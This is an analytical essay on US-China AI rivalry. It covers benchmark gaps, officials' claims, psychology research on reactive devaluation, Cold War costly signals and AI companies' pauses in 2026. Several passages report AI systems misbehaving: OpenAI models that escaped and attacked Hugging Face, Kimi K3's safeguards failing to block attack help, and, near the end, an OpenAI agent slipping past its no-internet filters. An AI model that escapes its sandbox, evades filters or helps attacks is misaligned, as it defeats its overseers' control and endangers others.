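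The gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek depends heavily on the test. They finished within three points of each other in three mathematics contests, but on a private test of translating code between programming languages, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and DeepSeek 44 percent. This helps explain why Chinese newspapers can cite a gap of 2.7 percent while American officials describe a comfortable lead. Private tests are better evidence because developers cannot train for them, but their secrecy also prevents Chinese skeptics from repeating them.

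CAISI has a stake in the outcome because its job includes advancing American leadership. But it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it has published findings that Lutnick probably did not want. In 2025 it reported that DeepSeek cost more to use than a comparable American model, but by 2026 DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven tests. In July CAISI (2026) judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, roughly level with an American model six months older.

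Britain joined the United States for the next evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Moonshot's model was far behind the leading American models in hacking but ahead of GLM-5.2, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

### Bessent's claim about cyberattacks

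On 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent went well beyond these findings. He told CNBC that Chinese models had spread around the world and that any AI-based attack now seen came from them. He called the models dangerous and said America's best defense was to keep its laboratories ahead, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*. He cited no evidence in the reported remarks.

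Bessent's claim is false as stated, because the models that attacked Hugging Face in July were OpenAI's own. Sherman (2026), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, pointed out that a Chinese open-source model helped with the defense. It would be reasonable to make the narrower claim that criminals can download a capable Chinese model with weak safeguards. The Chinese government could help with that kind of misuse by asking its developers to test their models before publishing them. Bessent's version leaves little room for such help, because it treats Chinese models as the source of the danger and an American lead as the remedy.

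### What Anthropic told the Senate

Anthropic's head of national security told a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party seeks "run-the-table dominance" of critical technologies rather than coexistence with the United States (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). He cited "dual circulation", a Chinese strategy that he said was meant to free China from foreign suppliers while making other countries depend on Chinese products.

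Chhabra said the United States and China were competing to build the best models, spread them abroad and use them at home. China had added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added, and had far more factories in which to use AI. But the best American chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and their makers produced perhaps a hundred times as many. He compared selling China advanced chips to the early competition over 5G telephone networks. Western suppliers, he said, had filled China's gaps until Chinese companies could crowd them out.

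His best evidence came from Xi, who told the Politburo in April 2025 that China had to "face up to the gap" in key technologies and seize the initiative. The remark shows that Xi wants China to catch up and lead, but not that he would reject every arrangement that makes both countries safer. A Chinese leader who only feared dependence on American chips would have said much the same.

Chhabra's account of the Party is also hard to reconcile with what Amodei proposed nine months later. If the Party will accept nothing short of dominance, there is no point in asking it to accept limits. Amodei's plan works only if the Party would accept limits that served its interests. That assumption is more modest and probably better.

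### What Beijing has proposed to the world

China prefers to make offers to many countries at once. It launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 and sponsored a UN resolution in 2024 on helping countries build AI capacity, according to People's Daily's *AI for good* (2026). In July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, it published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which calls on all parties to share infrastructure, agree on technical standards and assess risks together. The plan sets no limit on Chinese models and gives no one the right to inspect them.

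At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably be based in Shanghai. Xi promoted it at that year's APEC summit. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Asia Times (2026) counted partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South, and may have left out China itself.

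Chinese officials describe the organization as a platform for cooperation on innovation. Such a platform would require China to help run it and share some of what it knows, but China could still train new models as fast as it liked. A Chinese research academy made the summer proposal that came closest to a check on developers. It invited organizations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for evaluating models. A Chinese developer that took part in earnest would have to submit its models to tests it had not designed.

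Sending computers and engineers to two dozen countries would cost China real money, so it would be a costly signal, but it would signal a desire for influence rather than restraint. Many governments may want this help. In consultations before the UN's AI dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, while most others ranked safety first. A UN scientific panel found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China had about 15 percent, which leaves about 10 percent for all other countries.

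### Why Washington refuses

The United States objected to global AI rules before its present dialogue with China began. Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. The White House adviser sent to the Geneva dialogue spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. On 19 November 2026, at the APEC meeting in Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he acknowledged that the technology had harmful elements, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

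Trump also gave a simpler reason in July, saying "Whoever wins that race is probably going to win." He did not explain how a lead would become permanent, and the case for restraint depends heavily on whether it would.

Chhabra himself doubted that having the best model would be enough, warning that America could sprint ahead in building models and "still lose the marathon" if it was slow to use them. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, expects the winners to be the companies that install AI in factories. If they are right, no single advance would decide the race, and a short delay in training would do limited harm. Their argument would be much weaker if a model could disable a rival's defenses or rapidly improve itself, because that model might decide the contest before the use of AI in factories mattered.

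Trump's objection applies to international bodies, and his administration has treated talks with Beijing separately. Still, Bessent's November speech in New York contained no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

### Whether the doubts justify refusal

American skeptics are right that Beijing wants influence over the rules. It proposed the new organization, wants it based in Shanghai and presents China as a provider of solutions. But a government that helped write a rule often has more reason to follow it, and Washington could reject bad clauses individually. The United States is also gathering partners. Its Pax Silica initiative on chip and mineral supply chains had 24 signatories after its June summit, and 34 other countries joined the United States in a statement favoring AI growth. The better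 American argument against joining is that membership would lend authority to a body whose host had promised little.

The claim that Chinese companies cannot refuse the state is also largely true. Chinese law requires organizations to assist intelligence work, and Chhabra pointed to military-civil fusion, the policy of channeling commercial technology to the armed forces. But this control also makes a sincere promise from Beijing more reliable, because the government can order companies to stop work that a deal forbids. In the earlier example, a deal had a 0.65 chance of surviving when companies obeyed with probability 0.8, and the chance would rise to 0.81 if they always obeyed. The same control would make an insincere promise more dangerous, because Beijing could order companies to hide a forbidden project.

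American companies have more freedom, though not complete freedom. Tanner and colleagues note that in June Trump ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. A company could still keep such limits, but it would lose the government's business.

Bessent's prediction that China would not keep to a pause has the least direct evidence. The distillation campaigns, if the agencies describe them correctly, broke American companies' terms of use, which Beijing never accepted. Washington has not publicly offered China a mutual limit on AI development, so China has had none to break. Bessent's prediction is still a sound reason to object to a pause without checks, because the United States could lose its lead before it discovered any cheating.

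This objection is weak against the narrower cooperation that Scott Singer favors, on dangers both countries share. During the Hugging Face incident, for example, an American warning about the escaped models would have been useful to China regardless of what either government planned to do the following year.

### Charges that mirror each other

Officials and commentators in the two countries often accuse each other of nearly the same things.

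| Subject | American charge | Chinese charge |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Chinese companies distill American models through fake accounts | American companies distill Chinese models and complain when others do it |
| State and business | Beijing knew of the copying and uses companies for military ends | American security agencies protect private companies' profits |
| Global rules | Beijing wants an AI organization that it can lead | Washington wants rules that keep other countries behind |
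| Motive for the present policy | Chinese companies copy because they cannot get ahead | Washington wants talks because China is catching up |

The Americans have supported their claims about copying with numbers of accounts, dates and model names, although most of this evidence comes from companies that would benefit from tougher enforcement. The Chinese ministry named no American company. The Chinese have better evidence of containment, because Americans say openly that they want to hold China back. Chhabra told senators that the main question about China's chip shortage was how to "keep it that way for as long as possible".

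Each side also makes claims that its own evidence or recent events contradict. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times, accused Washington of using the talks to impose global AI rules, though Trump keeps rejecting such rules. Bessent blamed Chinese models for every AI attack four months after American models had carried out a famous one. CAISI estimates that the American lead has tended to stay at roughly eight months, which supports neither the American claim that China can only copy nor the Chinese claim that the lead is about to vanish.

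People's Daily makes a more specific complaint about propaganda, citing the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who found that an American group, Build American AI, had hired a marketing firm to pay for social media posts promoting American AI and portraying China's as a threat. This is checkable evidence of a paid campaign, but a lobby group ran it, not the government.

Outsiders can check claims about Chinese models more easily than claims about American ones. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and repeat CAISI's public tests on it. Anthropic bars Chinese-owned companies from using Claude, so a laboratory in Beijing would have to break the terms of use at issue in the distillation dispute to check Anthropic's reports about its models.

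## Whether rivals discount an offer because of who makes it

Chinese newspapers were harsher on Amodei's plan than on talks between the two governments, but the two differed in their terms as well as in who proposed them. Psychologists isolate the effect of the proposer by giving people identical proposals and changing only the supposed author.

In *Relational Barriers*, Bland and Ross (2008) define reactive devaluation as a tendency to value a compromise less once someone has offered it, especially if an adversary did so. They distinguish psychological barriers like this one from structural barriers, such as one side having to make the first concession, and from the secrecy and bluffing of hard bargaining. A negotiator who had dealt with those obstacles could still fail because of reactive devaluation.

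### One plan, several authors

In the best-known experiment, conducted during Ronald Reagan's presidency, Lee Ross, Constance Stillinger and colleagues asked American pedestrians about a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. The researchers attributed the plan to Reagan, to neutral policy analysts or to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Among people who thought the plan was Reagan's, 90 percent said it favored the United States or treated both sides evenly, compared with 80 percent for the analysts and 44 percent for Gorbachev. Someone can think a plan is fair and still oppose it, so these figures are not approval rates, although people sometimes quote them that way.

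Ross (1995), in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*, also discusses students who wanted Stanford University to sell its shares in companies doing business in apartheid South Africa. The university was considering two compromise plans, and students tended to think less of whichever one they believed it was about to adopt. An offer can therefore lose some of its appeal just because the other side made it.

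In *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) tested the idea in an ongoing conflict. Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan lower when they thought Palestinians had written it. In a second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both devalued a Palestinian plan when the researchers attributed it to the other side. Arabs and hawkish Jews also thought a proposal attributed to the dovish Israeli government was relatively bad for their own people, but dovish Jews did not. The hawks were judging their own country's government, so people can distrust a proposal even when its author isn't foreign. American opponents of a slowdown may react to Amodei's name much as some readers in Beijing do.

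A rival's response can also change how people see an offer. In *The Effect of News Coverage Concerning the Opponents' Reaction*, Israeli Jews read a news report about a concession their own side had proposed. They rated the concession more favorably if the report said the other side had rejected it. If AI diplomacy works the same way, favorable Chinese coverage of an American proposal could make it harder to win support for the proposal in Washington.

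### When the rival likes the deal

The American congressman Floyd Spence once said that if an arms treaty was in the Russians' best interests, "it cannot be in our best interest". Negotiation researchers call this belief the fixed-pie bias when both sides could in fact gain. Malhotra and Ginges (2010), in *Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements*, looked for this bias in a 2006 telephone survey of 450 Israelis. The survey was about the Geneva Accords, a plan for a two-state solution that unofficial Israeli and Palestinian delegations had negotiated in 2003.

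The interviewers asked people to imagine poll results on how other Israelis and Palestinians felt about the plan, then asked how they themselves would vote. The table gives the percentage who would vote in favor.

| | Most Palestinians support it | No information on Palestinians | Most Palestinians oppose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most Israelis support it | 59 | 58 | 54 |
| No information on Israelis | 49 | 55 | 49 |
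| Most Israelis oppose it | 36 | 30 | 52 |

The opinion of other Israelis mattered a good deal. On average, 57 percent would vote for the plan if most Israelis supported it, and 39 percent if most opposed it. Palestinian opinion made little difference. The figures were 48 percent if most Palestinians supported the plan and 52 percent if most opposed it.

Malhotra and Ginges think people also considered whether the agreement would last, since a side that feels cheated may not carry out its part. Support was 55 percent when the two publics held similar views (or when participants knew nothing about either) and 46 percent otherwise, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance. A rival's enthusiasm for an AI agreement likewise suggests both that the terms may favor the rival and that the rival has a reason to keep them.

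The study is only weak evidence against reactive devaluation, because it varied who supported the plan, not who wrote it. The imagined polls also had little effect on what people believed. On a seven-point scale, agreement that most Palestinians supported the plan averaged 3.5 among people who had imagined this and 3.0 among those who had imagined the opposite. With about 140 people in each group, the results are compatible with Palestinian support lowering the Israeli vote by as much as 15 points. In the bottom row, support rises from 36 to 52 percent when Palestinians oppose the plan too, which looks like fixed-pie thinking, but each figure comes from only about 50 people.

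### Why an author's name can be real evidence

Discounting a rival's proposal may be sensible. Someone who hears only a short description of an arms plan doesn't know the details, and knowing who proposed it helps them guess.

Suppose a third of all possible plans favor the United States, a third are even and a third favor the Soviet Union, and neither leader would propose a plan that favored the other side. Someone who knew only who proposed each plan should then be certain that Reagan's is at least fair to the United States. The chance would be 67 percent for the analysts' plan and 50 percent for Gorbachev's. These odds are invented, but they are not far from the 90, 80 and 44 percent in the experiment, so pedestrians with no bias could have given roughly the answers that Ross and Stillinger recorded.

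Malhotra and Ginges accept that such reasoning makes sense when people are unsure what a proposal is worth. But they cite Maoz and colleagues as evidence that negotiators devalue offers even when the terms have little or no ambiguity. They also cite an earlier study in which people devalued offers from someone they did not regard as an opponent. Hidden terms explain those results less convincingly. But even when a proposal is perfectly clear, its author may not honor it, and people may reasonably trust an adversary less to do so.

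### An experiment that could separate bias from inference

Researchers could show people the full text of a proposal and tell them that neutral mediators wrote it, that both leaders agreed to present it, and that a coin toss decided which of them did. The presenter's identity would then be no evidence about the terms or about either leader's willingness to keep them. If people who believed all this still liked the proposal less when the rival presented it, they would be showing a bias.

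Another method is to ask people beforehand how likely a trustworthy rival and an untrustworthy one would each be to make the offer. Researchers could use those answers to calculate how much each person's opinion of the rival should change, and compare that with how much it actually changes. In either design, they should ask separately whether the terms are good and whether the rival would keep them, as Malhotra and Ginges did in their survey.

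None of the experiments on authorship described above fully separates bias from reasonable inference. The pedestrians had to guess at much of the arms plan. The Stanford students could reasonably have supposed that the university would offer whichever plan cost it less. Maoz and colleagues came closer, because they used actual peace proposals and, in their third study, examined whether people interpret the same terms differently depending on the author. But differing interpretations can also be reasonable, since a vague clause often ends up meaning what its author later says it means. The experiments are good evidence that people discount an adversary's proposals, but they don't show how much of the discount is bias.

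The September agreement has this kind of vagueness because it doesn't define "incident." An American official who thought the wording was Chinese might suspect that it left out attacks by state hackers, while a Chinese official who thought it was American might suspect that it covered every crime committed with a Chinese open-weight model. With a precise definition, both officials would have less need to guess the word's meaning from the author's nationality.

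### Testing an AI proposal

No well-known experiment has tested an AI proposal this way in the United States or China. Ordinary opinion surveys are a poor substitute, because someone may favor cooperation on AI in general and still reject any plan attributed to the rival.

Bessent's suggestion that the two countries exchange methods for testing models would be a good proposal to use in an experiment, since either government could plausibly have made it. Researchers could attribute it to the White House, the Chinese Foreign Ministry or scientists from a third country, and ask people in both countries what they think of it. Chinese participants might hesitate to criticize a plan attributed to their own government, which would make the effect of authorship look larger than it is.

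A list experiment would reduce that problem. Half the participants see three unrelated statements, and the other half see the same three plus "I support this plan". Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with, so no individual reveals an opinion of the plan. If the averages are 1.5 and 2.1, about 60 percent support the plan.

The pedestrians' answers suggest that a neutral sponsor could help an AI proposal, but only if both countries saw the sponsor as neutral. Washington would be unlikely to see the proposed AI organization in Shanghai as neutral.

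### Concessions that look like weakness

Leaders can be as suspicious of a rival's concessions as of its proposals. In *The belief system and national images*, Holsti (1962) studied John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959. Holsti assumed that leaders act on their image of another country, accurate or not. Dulles's image of the Soviet Union became the standard example of an "inherent bad faith" model, which assumes that the rival is hostile by nature. When Soviet behavior became less hostile, Dulles attributed the change to weakness or failure, and his general opinion of the Soviet Union did not improve.

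In May 1956, for example, the Soviet Union announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. Dulles attributed the cut to a need for workers in industry and agriculture, and said he would rather have the men standing guard than making atomic bombs. He may have been right about the workers. But under his model, aggression was proof of Soviet hostility and restraint was proof only of weakness, so nothing the Soviet Union did could have counted in its favor.

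*The self-sealing rhetoric of John Foster Dulles* describes a similar pattern in Dulles's public statements on the Soviet "peace offensive" after Stalin's death and on Soviet disarmament efforts. He tended to credit good outcomes to his own efforts and blame bad ones on things beyond his control. But these statements are imperfect evidence of what he believed, because a secretary of state also speaks to reassure allies and persuade Congress.

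Dulles did change his mind somewhat. According to Ullrich's doctoral thesis, *American Perceptions of Destalinisation*, Dulles and President Eisenhower altered their perceptions of the Soviet Union in 1956, three years after Stalin died. Enough evidence can therefore overcome a bad faith model, but a three-year delay would be far too long for the dangers that Amodei expects within 6 to 12 months.

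Both sides in the AI dispute sometimes reason as Dulles did. Bessent attributed the AI talks to America's lead, while some Chinese commentators attribute them to China's progress in catching up. Either explanation could be true, but a government that negotiates out of weakness may still keep its word if the terms suit it. An analyst who suspects that officials hold a bad faith model can ask them in advance what the rival could do to change their minds. If they can't name anything, their distrust is very weak evidence about the rival's latest offer.

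### Why a costly act may convince the wrong people

Costly signals are supposed to overcome this suspicion. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) tested how Americans respond to such signals in two survey experiments about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. People tended to accept signals that fitted their existing beliefs and dismiss those that didn't. Those who had needed the least reassurance changed their views most, so the signals drove opinion further apart.

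Skeptics may have reasons besides prejudice for discounting an offer. If they believe Iran would have accepted the same limits just to escape sanctions, whether or not it meant to keep them, its acceptance gives them little reason to change their minds. To convince skeptics, a government has to do something they would not expect from one that planned to cheat.

Anyone offering to cooperate on AI needs to know what worries the people they have to convince. An American company that gives outside evaluators more access may impress Chinese scholars who already favor cooperation, but someone in Beijing who sees the chip controls as the real American policy has little reason to be persuaded.

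### From the public to officials

Most of these experiments used ordinary citizens. Officials can read the whole text of an offer, consult specialists and question the people who wrote it, so they should have less need to judge it by who made it. But they often hold firmer views about the rival than the public does. Dulles was far better informed about the Soviet Union than the public, and he still explained away its concessions.

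The public's reactions can constrain officials who do not share them. An American president who wanted to accept a Chinese proposal might need support from members of Congress whose voters would reject any offer from China. Chinese leaders do not face that kind of vote, but they too would have to explain why an American proposal was not a trap, after their own newspapers had spent months calling such proposals traps.

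Bland and Ross draw on years of work with people on both sides of the conflicts in Northern Ireland and between Israelis and Palestinians. Their lessons come from experience rather than controlled tests, but they concern people much closer to real negotiations. They found that each side tends to treat its own view as fact and expect the other side to become reasonable once it hears "the real situation". They also warn that a weaker party may respond coolly even to a concession that benefits it if it finds the process humiliating. Bessent's promise in May to spread "U.S. values" through the AI talks carried this risk.

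They add that each side must see that the other's losses are real before it will accept its own. Amodei's assurance that America could keep its lead despite a slowdown may have helped him at home, but it gave Chinese readers no American sacrifice to weigh against the one he was asking of China.

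## Acts of restraint that convinced a rival and acts that did not

During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow each tried to win the other's confidence with offers of restraint. Most failed, and the few that succeeded required large sacrifices. To compare them, we can ask what the government offered, what it would have to give up, how its rival interpreted the offer and what was revealed later. The same questions apply to a promise China made in 2015 and to the pauses American AI companies announced in 2026.

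### Offers that asked the rival to go first

After 1944, scientists and officials began debating whether governments could prevent a nuclear arms race and still share the benefits of atomic energy. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) follows this debate until 1951. On 14 June 1946, the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented his country's proposal to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control every dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mines, and its inspectors could enter any country. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of its existing ones, which then numbered about nine.

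The United States was offering to give up its monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world, but the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its own bomb project before the Americans dismantled anything. If the arrangement had collapsed halfway, American engineers would still have known how to build a bomb.

Baruch also made the terms harsher than his advisers had intended. He started from the Acheson-Lilienthal report, an American study that, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment. Baruch added penalties that no Security Council member could veto. The Soviet Union was usually outvoted at the United Nations, so the veto was its main protection there.

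Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Every country would first promise not to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy any it had within three months. Only the United States had any, and it would have had no way to know whether the Soviet Union was building its own. In 1947 the Soviet Union accepted periodic inspections, but the Americans considered them too limited.

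Historians later learned that in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb, and that his spies had obtained detailed information about the American design. He would probably have refused a more generous plan too. Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure that others could not arm themselves. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's 1972 study *The Baruch Plan* calls the plan an "early, serious attempt" at international control. It may have been serious, but it put off the American sacrifice, so the Soviet government could count that sacrifice as real only if it already trusted the United States.

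President Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal had a similar flaw. At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, he suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange blueprints of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph them. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet Party leader, called this espionage. The Americans would have given up little, because a Soviet diplomat in the United States could already buy maps and drive past air bases, but the Soviet Union would have lost much of its secrecy, one of its main military assets.

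Eisenhower had already approved the U-2 spy plane, and it began flying over the Soviet Union a year later without permission. Its photographs showed far fewer long-range bombers than the US Air Force had feared. Khrushchev had therefore been hiding weakness, so his refusal was poor evidence that he was planning an attack. Eisenhower said years afterwards that he had been sure the Soviets would turn him down, and a leader who expects a refusal risks almost nothing by making an offer, whatever its terms.

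In May 1955 Moscow made a more convincing concession, agreeing to withdraw its occupation troops from Austria in exchange for Austrian neutrality. Two years earlier, Eisenhower had named an Austrian treaty as one of the deeds that would show Soviet good faith, which made the withdrawal harder to dismiss. It helped persuade him to meet Soviet leaders at the Geneva summit, but not to accept their disarmament proposals.

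### Osgood's strategy of small concessions

The American psychologist Charles Osgood designed a strategy for rivals who trust each other too little to negotiate. He described it in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) and called it GRIT, short for Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction. A government announces a small concession in advance, explains that it is part of a policy of reducing tension, and carries it out on schedule even if the rival has promised nothing. The rival must be able to check the concession. The government invites a response but doesn't demand a particular one, and it keeps making concessions for a while if none comes. If the rival reciprocates, the next concession can be larger. The government resists if the rival takes advantage, and it never takes a step that would leave it unable to defend itself.

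The public announcement matters because a rival that notices an unannounced troop cut may attribute it to a tight budget. A government that has named a date will also embarrass itself if it doesn't act. If it continues without an immediate reward, it shows some patience that a government looking for a quick advantage might lack.

The usual example is a speech on 10 June 1963 in which President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Khrushchev allowed Soviet newspapers to print the speech in full, the two governments agreed on a hotline ten days later, and in August they signed a treaty with Britain that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that the treaty left out underground tests, which were much harder to detect from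 a distance.

Kennedy gave up little by announcing a halt to atmospheric nuclear tests in June 1963, because the United States had finished a large series of them the year before. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened him and Khrushchev eight months earlier, so they might have reached a treaty without his announcement. The episode shows that small concessions can start a useful exchange between leaders who already want one, but it is weaker evidence that they can persuade a leader who does not.

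Small steps also have a problem in theory, since an insincere government can copy them without giving up much. Suppose a trustworthy rival is 1.3 times as likely as an untrustworthy one to take each step. If each step were independent evidence, six of them would raise a belief of 0.3 that the rival is trustworthy to about 0.67, the level needed for restraint in the earlier game. But a government that fakes the first concession to gain its rival's confidence will probably fake the next five as well. The sixth therefore adds very little unless it requires a larger sacrifice than the first, which is why the "graduated" part of Osgood's plan is essential.

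Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recommends a similar progression for the AI dialogue. His working group would start with low-stakes information sharing and build up to real technical and political cooperation.

### Gorbachev's offers

Mikhail Gorbachev made one offer after another to the United States in the second half of the 1980s, and American officials changed their minds about him at very different times.

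#### The test moratorium of 1985

In July 1985, four months after taking power, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He invited the United States to join. The Reagan administration called the offer propaganda, pointing out that the Soviet Union had just completed a busy series of tests and could easily pause. It invited Soviet experts to observe a test in Nevada instead.

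Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times, and it lasted until February 1987. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during that time. The Soviet Union gave up more testing with each extension, which weakened the American objection that the pause merely followed a burst of testing. In 1986 Gorbachev even let scientists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, install seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan.

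None of this persuaded the United States to join, partly because the Reagan administration wanted to keep testing. It was developing new weapons and argued that a country relying on nuclear deterrence needed tests. It would have had these reasons even if it had trusted Gorbachev completely. A rival's failure to reciprocate is therefore weak evidence that it doubts an offer.

#### The INF Treaty of 1987

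The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, abolished both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Gorbachev also gave up the SS-23, a missile that Soviet officers thought had too short a range to be covered by the treaty.

To reach an agreement, Gorbachev accepted a proposal to abolish intermediate-range missiles that Reagan had first made in 1981, when many people assumed Reagan had chosen terms Moscow would refuse. Gorbachev also stopped insisting that British and French weapons count toward the total, and dropped his demand that Reagan limit the American missile defense program at the same time. Because the proposal was originally American, it was difficult for Americans to claim that the terms were a Soviet trick.

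He also let in American inspectors, who counted the missiles, watched their destruction and could visit former bases at short notice. For 13 years, American inspectors lived outside the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Earlier Soviet leaders had treated this kind of access as espionage.

But the treaty was also a good bargain for Moscow. It removed American Pershing II missiles from West Germany, and Soviet leaders feared those missiles could destroy command posts with only minutes of warning. An aggressive but sensible Soviet leader might have wanted them gone too. Gorbachev's acceptance of inspectors is probably better evidence of his intentions than the unequal cuts, because a leader who planned to rebuild the missiles in secret would have lost more by letting Americans in.

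#### The troop cuts of December 1988

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 men within two years, whatever the West did. He would withdraw and disband six tank divisions stationed in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. The Soviet army would have used those divisions in a surprise attack on Western Europe, and they also helped keep communist governments in power. A leader who wanted to keep either option would have sacrificed a great deal by withdrawing them.

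George H. W. Bush's administration began in January 1989 with a long review of policy toward Moscow. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, suspected that Gorbachev's peace offensive was meant to divide the Western allies. In May the White House spokesman said Gorbachev was throwing out arms control proposals in "drugstore cowboy" fashion. Most of the remaining doubters changed their minds only that autumn, when communist governments in Eastern Europe collapsed and Gorbachev did not send troops to save them.

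#### Which steps changed American minds

In May 1988, a reporter in Moscow asked Reagan whether he still considered the Soviet Union an evil empire, and he said he had been talking about "another time, another era". He said this more than six months before the troop cuts, so they cannot explain his change of view, although they may have helped to persuade others.

Andrew Kydd sees these years as a case of successful costly signaling, in which Gorbachev made concessions that an expansionist leader would have avoided. Keren Yarhi-Milo used archival evidence to reach a different conclusion in *Knowing the Adversary* (2014). She found that Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, relied heavily on their personal impressions of Gorbachev, while American intelligence agencies concentrated on Soviet military strength. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger saw much of the same evidence and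 remained hostile.

Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000), emphasize economic decline, which made Soviet military spending harder to sustain. If decline would have forced any Soviet leader to make the same cuts, the cuts were weak evidence of Gorbachev's intentions. They would still have reassured the West, because a country with fewer tank divisions is less dangerous whatever its leader wants. But decline doesn't explain everything he gave up. He could have saved money by disbanding units deep inside the Soviet Union, where they threatened nobody, and he could have done so without admitting American inspectors to Votkinsk.

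The explanations are hard to separate because the concessions, the summit meetings and the economic trouble all happened at around the same time. But the order of events suggests that personal contact persuaded some leaders early, and that the most suspicious leaders needed evidence of a kind that an aggressive Soviet Union could hardly have produced.

Throughout these years, the Soviet Union was also running a huge secret biological weapons program, in violation of a treaty it had signed in 1972. Western governments learned how large the program was after a senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in October 1989. The treaty had no inspectors, so the Americans could not check compliance as they could with the promise that Moscow kept.

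### The 2015 promise on commercial cyber theft

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to help its companies compete. The agreement did not restrict ordinary espionage. The United States gave up very little, since it said it did not steal secrets for its companies. China would have had to give up a cheap source of foreign technology, though Xi did not admit that his government had been using it.

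The American security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that the successful network break-ins it had observed by groups based in China had fallen by about 90 percent in two years. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met, so their agreement cannot have caused all of it.

Several other things had changed. In May 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies, and in the weeks before Xi's visit it threatened sanctions. Xi was also fighting corruption and reorganizing the armed forces, which gave him his own reasons to stop officers from hacking for private clients. Some hackers may also have become harder to detect. FireEye counted only the break-ins it could see, so its count would have fallen whether hackers stopped or hid their work better.

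Americans disagreed from the beginning about whether China was complying with the agreement. Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had attempted an intrusion the day after the announcement. In 2018 a senior official at the National Security Agency said that China was well outside the terms of the agreement, and that December the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with stealing business secrets on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations. The hacking returned during a trade war, when Xi had much less to lose by annoying Washington.

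Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, and blames part of its failure on the word "intent". An American company can sometimes show that a hacker copied its designs, but showing that the hacker's government intended to help a Chinese competitor is much harder. Most plausibly, American pressure and Xi's own reforms reduced the hacking for a time, and the agreement gave him a dignified way to announce a change he already had reason to make. Such a promise may be worth having, but it will probably last only as long as the pressure does.

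### The AI companies' pauses in 2026

Until the autumn of 2026, most of the restraint that American AI companies proposed depended on other companies or governments. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observed that in September Anthropic promised to take only one step alone, which was to admit outside evaluators. Actual pauses are more interesting signals because a company that stops work loses something whether or not anyone follows.

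#### OpenAI's pause in September

On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a gap in the company's filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It had already paused some work for two weeks that summer, after deciding that its unreleased Astra model posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's own written policy required the earlier pause, so the company at least followed its policy when that was inconvenient.

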